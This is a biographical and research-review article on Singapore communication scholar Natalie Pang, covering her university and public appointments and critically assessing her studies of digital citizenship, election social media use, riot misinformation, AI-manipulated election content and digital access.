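# Natalie Pang: career and research on digital citizenship, digital access and libraries

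## Training, university posts and public appointments

Natalie Pang, who appears in university records as Lee San Natalie Pang, is a communication and information scholar in Singapore. She studies how people take part in public life through the internet, what keeps some of them from using it well, and how communities hold and share knowledge. As of late 2026, she is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where she heads both the Department of Communications and New Media (CNM) and, as University Librarian, the university's libraries. Her term as librarian runs to 30 June 2028, according to her NUS staff profile, *Lee San Natalie Pang*.

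Her projects fall under four themes in the same university profile: digital citizenship (roughly, the ability to use the internet to take part in society), digital equity and well-being, digital humanities, and the data cultures of smart cities. She combines surveys with digital methods (the study of material people leave behind online) and has experience with longitudinal panels, in which researchers question the same people several times. NUS credits her with more than 40 journal articles, more than 50 conference papers, book chapters, commentaries and encyclopaedia entries, and external grants totalling over a million dollars.

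The publication counts are probably too low by now. The same figures appear in *Natalie Pang Lee San*, a biography on the website of Poynter, an American journalism institute, which dates from when she was still a deputy head and senior lecturer. Nobody seems to have updated them since her promotion. The profile's list of current projects may be just as old. It includes four: a community-based approach to digital well-being, the internet and Singapore's general election, digital acculturation, and a project on women, "green motherhood" and environmental citizenship online.

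### Degrees and early career

The fullest account of her training is *Lee San Natalie Pang*, an entry in Coursalytics, a commercial directory of executive courses. Such a directory is weak evidence for a person's degrees, but parts of the entry match her NUS profile almost word for word, which suggests that the site copied an older university biography.

Pang took her first degree, in commerce, at the University of Melbourne, where she became interested in the internet and information systems in the late 1990s. She then took a master's degree at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore in information studies, which covers libraries, archives and how people look for information. Her doctorate, from Monash University in Australia, dealt with cultural institutions and participatory technologies in rural communities, and it won her two awards there. Monash dates the doctorate to 2008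 and Coursalytics to 2009, but 2008 is the safer date because Monash granted the degree.

After her doctorate, she left full-time academic work for The Gallup Organization, the American polling and consulting company. She worked there on well-being projects in Asia and gave research advice to think tanks and public agencies, while also teaching as an adjunct at the Singapore University of Social Sciences. Coursalytics gives no dates or job title for her time at Gallup, but it must have fallen between the doctorate and 2011, so it lasted about three years at most. She later returned to the subject of well-being in her work at NUS, in connection with digital technology.

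In 2011 Pang joined NTU's Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information full time. She was an assistant professor there in 2015, when she published an article with her colleague Kai Khiun Liew and the independent scholar Brenda Chan. According to the article's contributor notes, her main interest was participation through new media, which she was studying in civic engagement and in information behaviour, or how people seek and use information. Her work on civic engagement grew into her later research on digital citizenship. She moved to NUS in 2017.

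### CNM, IPS and CTIC

Pang has affiliations with three NUS bodies. CNM, part of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, teaches journalism, public relations, visual design, game design and human-computer interaction, according to *Why Communications and New Media?*, the university's guide for prospective students. The Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a think tank founded in 1988, studies public policy in Singapore and proposes policy ideas. At the Centre for Trusted Internet and Community (CTIC), computer scientists and social scientists work together on online harms, false information and digital well-being.

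Pang's position at IPS is the least documented part of her career. The only evidence for it is the affiliation line in *Activism and the Duality of Digital Citizenship*, an essay that a Chinese cultural-studies website posted on 10 April 2020. The line lists IPS first and CNM second, with no job title. The biographies from NUS, Poynter and Coursalytics don't mention IPS. It is also unclear when she held the position, because the essay analyses online posts from 2014 to 2017 and cites reports from 2018, and she may have written it, including the affiliation line, well before the website posted it.

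By the end of that year CNM was treating her as one of its staff. In the National University of Singapore's *2020 in Review* (2021), the department named her among the colleagues who had spoken at an IPS forum on internet and media use in the 2020 general election. The review also reports that she commented on a polling-day programme, answered prospective students' questions live on social media, and led a drive to buy second-hand laptops for poorer families. This is consistent with either a joint appointment or a post at IPS that had already ended. The review does not establish her title or dates at the institute.

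Pang was a principal investigator, a researcher who leads a funded project, at the Centre for Trusted Internet and Community (CTIC). The centre used that title for her in its *News* from March 2020 to July 2022. On this evidence, she did not direct the centre. In March 2020, Janil Puthucheary, a junior minister, told Singapore's parliament that CTIC would study how societies recognise online harms and build responsible public discussion. Much of Pang's activity there was public commentary on those subjects.

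The centre lists a dozen of her commentaries and interviews from those two years or so, several with co-authors. Their subjects include messaging apps in a crisis, the consent of people who appear in viral posts, WhatsApp's terms of service, older people's smartphone habits and the regulation of online safety. In July 2021 she and three colleagues, Chew Han Ei, Elmie Nekmat and Lee Mong Li, worked with the Ministry of Communications and Information to launch an alliance against online harms, especially those aimed at women and girls.

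No item on the list names her after July 2022, when she became University Librarian. She may have had less time for commentary. Her NUS profile lists a current project on digital well-being with CTIC funding, so the gap in the list does not show that she left CTIC.

### The citizens' dialogue of October 2020

Pang also led the Singapore leg of "We, the Internet", which CTIC organised. The project put questions about the future of the internet to members of the public in many countries on the same day. Missions Publiques, an independent company that works to bring citizens' views into official decisions, started it. The method was deliberative. Unlike respondents to a typical opinion poll, participants would learn about a question and then discuss it before settling on recommendations.

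India Education Diary's *NUS Centre for Trusted Internet and Community organises first ever citizens' dialogue* (2020) carried the plan ahead of the event. On Saturday 10 October, each participating country would invite 100 citizens, whether or not they had internet access. Seventy-eight countries had agreed to join, which would have meant about 7,800 people if every country filled its places, and the organisers billed the event as the largest global citizens' dialogue ever held. Four sessions were common to all countries:

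- digital identity
- the digital public sphere
- digital inclusiveness
- artificial intelligence

The organisers wanted participants to approach most of these through COVID-19. Each country would add a fifth session on a digital topic suited to its circumstances, and the announcement left Singapore's choice open. Pang described the day as "an opportunity for citizens to voice their concerns" and to help shape how the internet develops.

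The recommendations were to go to local, regional and international decision-makers, and to that year's Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy. The forum does not make policy, so no one was obliged to act on the citizens' proposals. The coalition behind the project included the European Commission, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Swiss and German governments, and Google and Facebook, which both had a stake in the answers.

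It is hard to judge how well the Singapore dialogue worked, because CTIC's news list includes the event but no attendance figure or recommendations. It is also unclear whether the offline citizens it was designed to include took part, since the organisers' announcement directed people to register online. The organisers may also have recruited participants by other means.

### Leadership posts since 2022

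Pang became deputy head of CNM on 1 January 2022 and University Librarian on 1 July that year. Both dates come from the NUS profile, and she confirmed the second in her foreword to *2022*, an annual review by NUS Libraries. The first post is in the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences and the second is in the university's central administration. She held both for a time, according to *Dr Natalie Pang*, a biography on the website of the publisher Elsevier.

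The Coursalytics entry lists her as both senior lecturer and librarian, so she was still a senior lecturer when she took over the libraries. She was promoted soon afterwards, between signing the foreword to the libraries' review of 2022 as "Dr" and the foreword to NUS Libraries' *2023* as "Associate Professor".

NUS gives no date for the start of her headship. The National Heritage Board's *NHB Boards Subboards and Advisory Panels as of 30 April 2024* (2024) lists Audrey Yue, a professor of media, culture and critical theory, as head, probably of CNM. If so, Pang succeeded Yue after April 2024, and she seems to have been in post by September of that year. Her NUS profile still lists the deputy headship, with no end date, below her title as head. That entry is most likely out of date, since she is unlikely to hold both posts.

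Pang appears to have kept both posts in 2026. She wrote her foreword to the libraries' review of 2025, *A year of growing and learning together*, after December 2025 and signed it as University Librarian. NUS still lists her in both.

### Outside appointments

The National University of Singapore's undated biography, *Natalie Pang*, has the longest list of her outside roles. NUS calls her head of CNM there, so the text probably dates from mid-2024 or later. It gives no start or end dates for the roles, and any of them could have ended since then.

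Four are seats on the editorial boards of academic journals: *Communication Theory*, the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, the *International Journal of Information, Diversity, and Inclusion* and the *Asian Journal of Communication*. Board members typically advise the editors and review submissions. Coursalytics lists only the last two journals, and Elsevier lists only the one on diversity and inclusion. She may have joined the other boards later, though short biographies often leave things out.

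Pang is also a member of UNESCO's Inclusive Policy Lab, the UN agency's network for gathering expertise on policies that reduce exclusion. In Singapore she sits on the Media Literacy Council, which promotes safe and discerning use of media, and on the Films Appeal Committee, which hears appeals against official decisions on films.

Pang also serves on the Heritage Advisory Panel of the National Heritage Board, a state body, and on the executive committee of the Singapore Heritage Society, a volunteer-run charity that dates from 1987 and campaigns independently for conservation. The society's interests include the Bukit Brown cemetery, Chinatown and historic modern architecture. CNM's page for prospective students also lists her as a board member of the Southeast Asian Cultural Heritage Alliance.

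NUS also lists Pang as a member of TikTok's Safety Advisory Council, presumably the one for Asia Pacific. Arjun Narayan Bettadapur, then TikTok's director of trust and safety for the region, described the council's work in *Introducing the TikTok Asia Pacific Safety Advisory Council* (2020). Members advise on content moderation, the rules and decisions about what users may post. They meet TikTok's regional leaders every quarter and submit formal recommendations on matters such as child safety, digital literacy, mental health and human rights.

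TikTok did not promise in that announcement to adopt the council's recommendations, so membership alone is not evidence that Pang has changed the company's policies. She was not among the seven founding members, so she must have joined later if this is the right council. The founding member from Singapore was Yuhyun Park of the DQ Institute, which became CTIC's partner in research on digital well-being in March 2021.

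Besides her dealings with TikTok, Pang has written policy papers and reports for public agencies in Singapore and for international firms and forums, including Facebook, the Mozilla Foundation and the Internet Governance Forum, according to NUS. Coursalytics also lists the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii. Her ties to TikTok and Facebook are relevant to her research on social media, but NUS gives no terms or sums for the work, and being listed as a client is not evidence that a company influenced her findings.

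## Digital citizenship, elections and misinformation

In her essay on activism and "duality", Pang starts from the common view of digital citizenship as an ability to take part in society online, which Karen Mossberger and two co-authors set out in a 2008 book. Pang objects that this definition takes for granted what taking part means. Researchers who use it tend to ask what keeps people from voting, volunteering or joining campaigns, assuming that a good citizen does these things. That assumption comes from Western political traditions. Pang argues that in Singapore the link between civic participation and good digital citizenship is not always clear.

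Her alternative is to study what people think a good citizen does. She treats online activism as one place where they express and argue about those beliefs. This widens digital citizenship from an ability to a set of competing ideals, though she notes that people also need time and material security to live up to any of them.

### How activism could change the activist

The "duality" in the essay's title, a term from Anthony Giddens's structuration theory, means that people act on ideas they already hold about citizenship, and that acting can change those ideas. For example, someone who thinks citizens should mainly vote and obey the law might join a campaign because it matters to a close friend, and come to believe that protest is part of citizenship too.

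Pang describes the same loop for social identity. Many women joined #MeToo because they had experienced sexual harassment, and telling their stories strengthened their sense of belonging to a group with a common cause. She also cites a 2015 study by Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein on low-effort activism, such as liking a Facebook page. People who did this became less likely to attend a panel discussion or sign a paper petition. But they felt more attached to their group, which raised their intention to join other action later.

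The result supports Pang's claim that action shapes identity, although an intention to act later is weaker evidence than action. It also lends some support to critics such as Evgeny Morozov, who worried that online campaigns attract people because joining takes so little effort.

### Pink Dot and Wear White

In her research on citizenship, Pang compared two opposed movements in Singapore. Pink Dot, which began in 2009, is an annual gathering in support of LGBTQ+ people. A Muslim religious teacher started Wear White in 2014 to campaign for traditional family values and against homosexuality. Christians joined the campaign, and in 2016 some took the lead in promoting it.

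Pang did a thematic analysis of online posts from both movements between 2014 and 2017, looking for recurring ideas. She took her two main categories, allegiant and assertive citizens, from the political scientists Russell Dalton and Christian Welzel. Allegiant citizens value order, trust institutions and prefer to work through the authorities. Assertive citizens care more about being heard, trust institutions less and are more willing to challenge people in power nonviolently.

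Wear White was mostly allegiant. Its supporters appealed to tradition, defended existing policies and cited the government's "pro-family" measures. Some called themselves the "conservative majority" and set themselves apart from LGBTQ people.

Pink Dot was more divided. In 2017, new rules barred foreign sponsors and limited the rally to citizens and permanent residents. Some supporters objected to the control and the loss of open participation, while others defended the rules and argued they could help the movement. Posts were also split over tactics. Some criticised the rallies as "mass picnics" and called for more direct action, while others recommended conventional steps such as writing to a minister.

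Allegiant posts in both movements treated research evidence as authoritative, and many posts cited religious texts. Assertive posts relied more on personal stories.

The split within Pink Dot is the most useful finding because it is evidence against assuming that everyone in a protest movement shares one view of citizenship. But Pang does not report how many posts she analysed, how she selected them or whether she checked that a second reader would classify them the same way. Her analysis can show that a view was present, but not how common it was. People who post may also differ from people who only attend.

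Posts also don't reveal motives. A Pink Dot supporter who defended the 2017 rules may have trusted the government, or may have thought that compliance was the only way to keep the event going. The duality claim is about people changing, so to test it, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after they took part. On this evidence, ideas of citizenship compete inside a movement, but the claim that activism changes them remains a hypothesis.

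### Earlier work on blogs and protest

Pang has been interested in these questions since the 2011 general election. In a 2024 presentation, *Internet and the Elections*, she described blogs as dominant in the 2011 and 2015 campaigns, alongside parties' websites and Facebook pages. With Debbie Goh, a colleague at NTU, she studied the sentiment of political blogs (for, against or neutral) and asked whether they could serve as "rhetorical publics", places where citizens form opinions through argument.

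Goh and Pang also studied a 2013 protest against a government White Paper on population. They looked at frames, the ways organisers present an issue to win support. Motivational frames, which give people reasons to act, were the most common, followed by diagnostic frames, which say what is wrong, and prognostic frames, which propose a remedy. The organisers apparently put more effort into rousing people than into setting out a solution.

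In her later essay, Pang pointed out that studies of how organisers present a movement leave out the ideas of citizenship that emerge from it. Pang and Goh's *Are we all here for the same purpose?* looked at participants instead. It examined the link between using social media for information and "individualized collective action", in which people join a shared cause through personal connections to it, not necessarily through an organisation.

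### Comparing the 2015 and 2020 elections

In her election surveys, Pang distinguishes three kinds of social media use. Expressive use means voicing opinions, for example in a post or comment. Informational use means seeking or sharing information about the election. Relational use means keeping up ties with people or making new ones. She kept these three from a 2015 review of social media and citizen engagement that she worked on with Marko Skoric, Qinfeng Zhu and Goh, which also listed identity-building and entertainment uses.

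In *Online engagement*, Pang and Woo asked how these uses changed between the 2015 and 2020 general elections. Pang presented the results at an IPS forum in October 2020. The 2020 data came from an online survey of 2,018 eligible voters by the polling company YouGov (Neo, 2020, *Report on Forum on Internet and Media Use in GE2020*).

The two surveys questioned different people, so Pang and her co-author, Yue Ting Woo, matched similar respondents. They sorted both groups by age, gender and ethnicity, and then ordered the people in each subgroup by household income. If each survey included three Malay women in their forties, for example, they would pair the woman with the lowest household income in 2015 with the one with the lowest in 2020, and do the same for the middle and highest incomes. Pang and Woo could then compare each 2015 respondent with her counterpart in 2020.

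The table gives the averages on five-point scales. For use, a higher score means more frequent use, and for trust it means greater trust.

| Measure | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive use | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| Informational use | 2.03 | 2.68 |
| Relational use | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| Trust in Singapore mass media | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| Trust in personal communication | 2.55 | 2.97 |

Only informational use changed by a large amount. Expressive use rose by a small but statistically significant amount, and most people still rarely posted about the election. Relational use did not change significantly. Trust in personal communication (election information received through messaging apps) rose more than twice as much as trust in mass media but remained lower.

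In her 2024 presentation, Pang gave the same averages and credited them to an article that she and Woo published in 2022. The 2020 slides list a sample size of 1,390, but the generational groups elsewhere in them add up to 1,595.

Matching is better than comparing two unmatched samples because it stops a difference in age or income from looking like a change over time. It is weaker than following the same people, because two women of the same age, ethnicity and income can still differ in education, party loyalty or interest in politics, and any of these could affect what they do online.

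This weakness matters more for the next step, in which Pang and Woo looked for predictors of the rise in expressive use. General social media use was the strongest predictor (coefficient 0.28), ahead of mass media use, political conversation and trust in personal communication. Lower political knowledge (−0.11) and lower trust in mass media (−0.08) were also associated with more expression. Together, these predictors accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

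Pang and Woo concluded that decreased trust in mass media "results in expressive engagement", but their design can't support that because the "change" within each pair is a difference between two different people. If the woman from 2020 trusts newspapers less and posts more than her counterpart from 2015, it does not follow that anyone lost trust or began to post. The result mainly shows that, among people from similar backgrounds, those with less trust in mass media post more. A single survey could find that pattern without establishing which causes which. The coefficients also differ between presentations. The one for trust in personal communication is 0.13 in the 2020 slides and 0.20 in the 2024 slides.

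Pang's explanation for a decline in political conversation has a similar problem. Every generation reported talking about the election less in 2020 than in 2015, by between 0.5 and 0.9 points. According to Neo, Pang suggested at the forum that people were airing their views on social media instead. But in the paired data, more conversation went with more expression, the opposite of what one would expect if posting had replaced talking. The pandemic is a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline, since people met less often in July 2020.

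Among voters aged 56 and over, average scores on the surveys' factual questions about politics fell from 68% to 59%. Some of the six questions were about politicians who ran in the election, so the quiz probably changed between the two years, and part of the drop may reflect harder questions. Pang saw the link between low political knowledge and expression as a reason to encourage citizens to be informed as well as active.

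### More expression in 2025

Expressive use rose much more by the next election. Soon, Pang and Quek (2026), in *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, surveyed 2,071 voters online in the two and a half weeks after polling day. Their average for expressive use was 2.74, up from 1.99 in 2020. (The 2020 figure in the matched comparison was 1.96, presumably because matching left some respondents out.)

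Some of this increase may come from a change in the measure. The earlier scores covered four types of platform: YouTube, forums, social networking sites and messaging apps. The 2025 score averaged six platforms, including TikTok, one of the three that people used most for expression. Adding a popular platform raises the average even if nobody posts more on the others.

Soon and colleagues suggest two causes: the pandemic made Singaporeans more willing to express political views online, and newer platforms make posts more visible and lasting. Because the 2020 survey took place during the pandemic, the first explanation depends on their argument that COVID-19 set off a broader cultural shift that continued afterwards. They did not test this in their survey.

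Unexpectedly, people aged 60 and over had the highest average for expressive use (2.89), ahead of those aged 21 to 34 (2.74). Older people who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable online, which would inflate their score. The breakdown by education is harder to accept. It puts people with secondary schooling or less at 3.58, but the three education groups, weighted by size, average about 2.96, well above the reported overall average of 2.74.

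Older voters also seem to trust personal communication more than they did. In 2020, those aged 56 and over trusted it clearly less than mass media. In 2025, 62.2% of people aged 60 and over called messages from colleagues trustworthy, the highest share for any source and just ahead of radio and newspapers. The surveys used different age bands and asked about personal contacts in different detail, so the size of the shift is uncertain. If the shift is real, older voters have become more likely to believe false information that reaches them through an acquaintance.

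### False messages in the Little India riot

Pang had written two papers with Joshua Ng on how false information spreads, both about a riot in Singapore's Little India district on 8 December 2013. The riot followed a fatal traffic accident, lasted about two hours, and injured 54 responding officers and eight civilians. The National Library Board (NLB) says about 300 people rioted and describes the riot as the country's worst public violence in more than four decades.

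*Twittering the Little India Riot* (Pang and Ng, 2015) examines the public response in tweets posted during and after the riot. Signs of emotion were most dominant in the first hour. As events went on, people wrote less about themselves and more about the community. Most of the activity was retweets. Negative tweets dominated, but users were more likely to retweet positive ones, such as those that thanked or praised the people involved.

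The second paper, *Misinformation in a riot* (Pang and Ng, 2017), dealt with misinformation, which is false information whether or not the person who passes it on means to deceive. It used misinformation to examine two-step flow, the theory that information reaches most people through opinion leaders and not directly from its source. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1940s from research on American voters. Some people followed the campaign closely in newspapers and on the radio, and others got the news from them.

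Pang and Ng used Twitter data to build two collections of misinformation about the riot and described the users involved. They identified opinion leaders with measures such as online social influence and the ratio of followers to accounts followed.

Misinformation mostly spread as the theory predicts, from opinion leaders to the wider public. Tweets disputing it followed this pattern less consistently, because they did not always come from opinion leaders. If a widely followed account spreads a rumour and an ordinary user corrects it, many people may see only the rumour. In an emergency, officials might therefore do better to persuade well-followed users to share a correction than to just publish it themselves.

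A simpler explanation for the main result is that any message, true or false, travels further from an account with more followers. A follower ratio describes an account's audience but does not indicate whether that audience looks to the account's owner for guidance. Evidence of opinion leadership would have to show that people believed or shared a rumour because of who had posted it.

### Private messages and the limits of research

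Researchers can see who posted what in public tweets, but not on WhatsApp and similar apps, where Singaporeans increasingly trust what they receive. In 2020, Pang and Woo published a systematic review of research on WhatsApp and civic and political engagement. At the IPS forum that year, Pang said that the viral messages of the election had named particular candidates or looked like the "morning greetings" images common in group chats. Neo reports that she also said quantitative research could not establish whether such messages change behaviour, because of the ethical problems of studying private networks.

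Pang returned to the problem before the 2025 election, in an interview for Baharudin (2025), in *Community's Role Key in Battle Against Disinformation in GE2025*, an article in *The Straits Times*. She said that Singapore's high internet and social media use made it more vulnerable. Anonymity and encrypted platforms, she added, can make it "much harder to detect disinformation campaigns" and to limit their spread. (Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive.)

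Her example was QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that began on the anonymous forum 4chan in 2017. She said its false stories had spread across platforms and influenced voters in the 2020 presidential election. QAnon is a better example of anonymity than of encryption, since anyone could read 4chan.

### AI-generated content in the 2025 election

Pang worked with Carol Soon and Samantha Quek on the 2025 election survey, which included questions about AI-manipulated content. About 64% of respondents said they had rarely or never come across such content during the election, and about 36% said they had seen it at least sometimes. Roughly two-thirds agreed that deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) made it hard to know what to trust online.

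Soon and colleagues offer several reasons why so few people reported seeing manipulated content. There may have been little of it, or a new law may have deterred people from making it. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information warned in its *Joint Advisory on Online Conduct During General Election* that people who published manipulated content during the election period could be liable if it misrepresented a candidate's words or actions. Another reason is that much of the content was on TikTok, which many voters don't use. The broadcaster CNA found 73 AI-generated or manipulated election videos there in five days of April, including some that showed politicians in football kit or imperial robes.

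Soon and colleagues are most worried by the explanation that voters saw fakes and did not recognise them. The survey can't rule this out because it relied on what people noticed. About 53% of respondents were confident that they could identify manipulated content, but the researchers cite an experiment by Nils Köbis and others in which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy for 13 of 16 videos.

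70% of respondents had confidence in the government to deal with the risk, and 58% had confidence in technology companies. Pang and her co-authors recommend helping older people judge what they read on online forums and offering literacy programmes that keep pace with AI, but they do not propose new duties for platforms.

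## Digital access and well-being

Pang's research on digital access concerns people who are offline or who get online only through an old phone or a borrowed laptop, whereas her election surveys reached people who were already online. She argues for universal digital access, meaning that everyone has a suitable device, a usable connection and the necessary skills. Her main collaborators are Irene Ng, a social work scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who studies poverty, and Lim Sun Sun of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to NUS's *Towards Universal Digital Access* (2020), Ng led the project, and Pang, Lim and Benjamin Ang of the Internet Society's Singapore chapter were co-investigators.

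### What the national figures leave out

In 2019, 89% of resident households in Singapore had a computer and 98% had internet access, according to the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Ng, Lim and Pang (2022) object in *Making universal digital access universal* that these figures do not show who owns the device, how long each person can use it or how good the connection is. A family with one laptop counts as having a computer, even if three children have online lessons at the same time. A household counted as having internet access can also run out of mobile data halfway through the month.

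Skills are a separate problem. Only one in two Singaporeans felt able to perform important digital tasks in 2021, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Key Findings from 2021 Digital Readiness Survey* (2022).

The table compares IMDA's national figures with two surveys of families. The first survey is the Singapore Longitudinal Early Development Study (SG LEADS), as reported by the online magazine Rice Media. The second is a family service centre's survey, which appears in Daughters of Tomorrow's *Digital Divide In-Focus* (2022). IMDA's 2022 figures come from its *Singapore Digital Society Report 2023* (2023).

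| Households | No internet | No computer |
|---|---|---|
| All resident households, 2019 (IMDA) | 2% | 11% |
| Families in rental flats (SG LEADS) | 8% | 44% |
| Households with children, 2021 (family service centre) | 21% | 39% |
| All resident households, 2022 (IMDA) | 1% | 10% |
| Seniors-only households, 2022 (IMDA) | 7% | 36% |

The family service centre's result applies only to the households it reached, not to all poorer families. Still, about four in ten families in each survey had no computer.

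National figures also depend on what officials count. In the government's 2023 household expenditure survey, 90.8% of households had internet access, 82.5% had a personal computer and 71.7% had a laptop, according to SingStat, the national statistics department. The first two shares are lower than IMDA's for 2022. IMDA counts tablets as computers, while SingStat's *Ownership of Consumer Durables* lists them separately, which probably explains much of the gap in computer ownership.

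Poorer households are catching up in digital access. Malay Mail (2019) reported that internet access in one- and two-room public flats rose from 22% in 2012/13 to 45% in 2017/18. SingStat found further significant increases in computer and internet access by 2023, both in these flats and among the poorest fifth of households.

Other gaps remain even where nearly everyone has an internet connection. In *Technological Attitudes, Devices, and Skills at Work and at Home*, Tan, Deepa and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults up to their early forties. Ng was on the team, but Pang was not. In 2022, 93% of people with secondary schooling or less had fixed broadband at home, compared with 99% of degree holders. But among those who mainly used a laptop or desktop, only 43% of the less educated group did not have to share it, compared with 82% of graduates. In 2025, 27% of the less educated group and 61%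 of graduates rated themselves proficient with AI tools.

### Research with charities during COVID-19

When Singapore went into lockdown in 2020, two of the three researchers who wrote the 2022 paper were helping to find donated laptops for poor families, and one had worked in public education on digital skills. As they published commentaries and spoke at webinars, charities and volunteers began contacting them with their own experiences. The three turned this work into participatory action research, in which researchers work with people close to a problem to understand and change it.

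From October to December 2020, they held six group discussions and interviewed the leaders of two non-profit organisations that gave away laptops. They also exchanged messages with social agencies and visited Engineering Good, a charity that refurbishes computers. They later presented their proposals to officials and took the officials' reactions into account. *From Digital Exclusion to Universal Digital Access in Singapore* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer account, credits social workers, technology charities and a migrant support group, and includes an interview with two migrant workers.

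Most participants were people who helped the digitally excluded. They could explain well how support schemes failed because they saw many families run into the same problems. But the researchers did not draw a representative sample, so they could not tell how common each obstacle was. They also worked through networks whose members already wanted wider access. The 2021 report puts the digitally excluded at 10% of the population, but that figure seems to come from national data on computers, not from the fieldwork.

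### The obstacles

A government scheme called NEU PC Plus had subsidised computers and broadband for low-income households with students since 1999. The Ministry of Education still had to lend out about 12,500 laptops and tablets during the lockdown, and Engineering Good had provided more than 3,000 refurbished laptops by November 2020.

Ng and colleagues found several reasons for the shortfall. Some families had never heard of the scheme, and some needed a second laptop but qualified for only one. Students had to ask their school for the form, which could be embarrassing, and each application then went through the school, the ministry and IMDA. Other families relied on phones and saw no need for a computer, partly because they had never owned one. Some parents did not know how to plug in a laptop and switch it on. Families who borrowed a laptop were sometimes afraid to use it in case they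 had to pay for damage.

The main schemes did not cover some adults who wanted to study. One woman, whom the researchers call Devi, attended a government-subsidised technology course on a laptop lent to her child. She had to return it when the school semester ended, and Engineering Good gave her another within a week.

Connections were also unreliable. Some rental flats had no broadband points, and some households could not afford a subscription. Donors sent mobile dongles, but these had data limits and could not support several people at once.

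Many older people had smartphones but could do little with them. Some misunderstood their mobile plans and ran up large bills, while others stopped using data because they feared the cost. Seniors could take digital classes in several languages, but found that banking apps and Singpass, the national digital identity service, were in English. Those who forgot their passwords had to ask others for help, which exposed them to fraud.

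IMDA employed more than 1,000 "Digital Ambassadors" to teach people individually, often at community centres. This suited seniors who could get there and already wanted to learn. The charity TOUCH Community Services found that seniors soon forgot what they learned in a workshop, and later had volunteers coach them remotely.

Migrant workers needed apps to report their health, travel to work and send money home, but many had phones too old to run them. Most of the apps were in English, and without Singpass, workers had to manage several accounts and passwords. One of the two workers interviewed, "Tobi", used two phones to teach a friend to send money, making a video call on one and demonstrating each step on the other.

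### The proposed framework

Ng and colleagues propose that the state first invest in digital infrastructure. Policymakers would then identify vulnerable groups and work out what each lacks in devices, connections and skills. Finally, they would make those resources affordable and automatic, so that people would not have to discover a scheme and prove they need it. Throughout, they would introduce new technology to the most excluded users first, to find problems before a national launch. The specific aims are:

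- **Devices:** one device for each person and a laptop for each learner, with laptops built into course fees, school book lists and financial assistance. Technology charities would help with support and replacements.
- **Connection:** internet in every home, and new networks such as 5G in disadvantaged communities first.
- **Skills:** essential services in people's own languages, with secure but simple interfaces; digital education for students and parents, starting in schools with more low-income students; and mentoring over a period of time.

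The state would lead, with charities and companies as partners. Companies could sponsor Wi-Fi for housing blocks, and large technology firms could pay a tax or levy. The model is a Taiwanese fund to which telecommunications companies contribute according to market share.

The case for automatic enrolment is stronger than the case for universal provision. The fieldwork shows that people miss out when they have to apply, but the government could prevent much of this by automatically enrolling families who already receive financial assistance. A universal scheme would also pay for families who can afford their own laptops. Ng and colleagues argue that digital inequality would probably cost society more than universal provision, but they estimate neither cost.

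### What the government did next

The Ministry of Education moved its target date for every secondary student to have a laptop from 2028 to 2021. The ministry made this decision before the January 2021 report came out, so the report cannot have caused it. Parents still had to buy the laptops, and poorer families had to apply for subsidies.

By 2023, IMDA was offering subsidised access to lower-income households through the DigitalAccess@Home scheme, and subsidised phones and mobile plans to lower-income seniors. Families still have to apply for DigitalAccess@Home, and household income still affects their eligibility. IMDA encourages them to check their eligibility online first, which is awkward for people without internet access, but staff also help by phone and in person.

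The government has also promised to be "Digital First" but not "Digital Only", which means keeping essential services available offline. This protects people who may never go online, while the framework by Ng, Lim and Pang is mostly about helping them get online.

### Public attitudes to digital access

In the newspaper commentary *Why digital poverty deserves greater attention*, Ng, Lim and Pang (2021) warned that digital divides would deepen social divisions if nobody dealt with them. Three years later, Pang and Ng published a study of public attitudes with Arthur Soh, Santosh Kumar and Ng Bee Leng.

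The data came from a poll of 857 people that Allkin Singapore, a social service agency, ran as part of a campaign for universal access. It asked about people's own digital needs, their views of access across society and their support for the campaign's goals. The researchers used regression to relate the answers to respondents' backgrounds and analysed their written comments.

The National University of Singapore's *Campaigning for digital equality* (2026) reports that more than 80% of respondents supported the goals, which included laptops for all students, smartphones for all adults and subsidised internet connections. Younger people were more likely to see digital resources as necessary. Some older and poorer respondents were less interested, and said they knew little about technology or did not need it for work.

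Most surprisingly, Ng, Soh and colleagues found that people in public and social services had more sympathy for digitally vulnerable people than other respondents did, but held more "neoliberal" views about how to distribute digital resources, meaning that they favoured individual responsibility and limited state help over universal provision. The study also found that attitudes to digital access did not follow from attitudes to adopting technology.

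The 80% figure is weak evidence of national opinion because people who answer a campaign's poll may already support it. It is also weak evidence of who respondents think should pay, since they could want every student to have a laptop and still think that only poor families should get one free. *Overcoming Digital Poverty and Inequality* (Ng and Tan, 2024), a withdrawn conference abstract, reports that a substantial group in the same poll preferred means-tested support. Ng and Tan also drew on a survey of young adults and interviews with 20 households that had received donated laptops, and found that low-income young people often saw no need for digital resources. A free laptop scheme, whether universal or means-tested, does little for people who don't want to use the laptops.

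### From access to digital well-being

Digital well-being is the extent to which using digital technology supports or harms people's lives. Someone with a good phone and a fast connection can still lose sleep or fall for a scam, so we can't judge from access alone whether technology makes people's lives better. In 2021, the year of the first access report, Pang also wrote a commentary warning that older people were spending too much time on their smartphones.

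Her CTIC-funded project on the subject is "Achieving Digital Well-being: A community-based approach". The title suggests that she looks to communities for support, not only to individual habits, but the National University of Singapore does not describe the project's participants, methods or results.

This project is separate from the Digital Wellbeing Indicator Framework, which CTIC developed with the DQ Institute. In 2024, CTIC arranged with Fudan University to test the framework in Chinese cities and with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to use it in Taiwan. CTIC does not name Pang in its announcements about the framework, and her post at the centre is not evidence that she helped design it.

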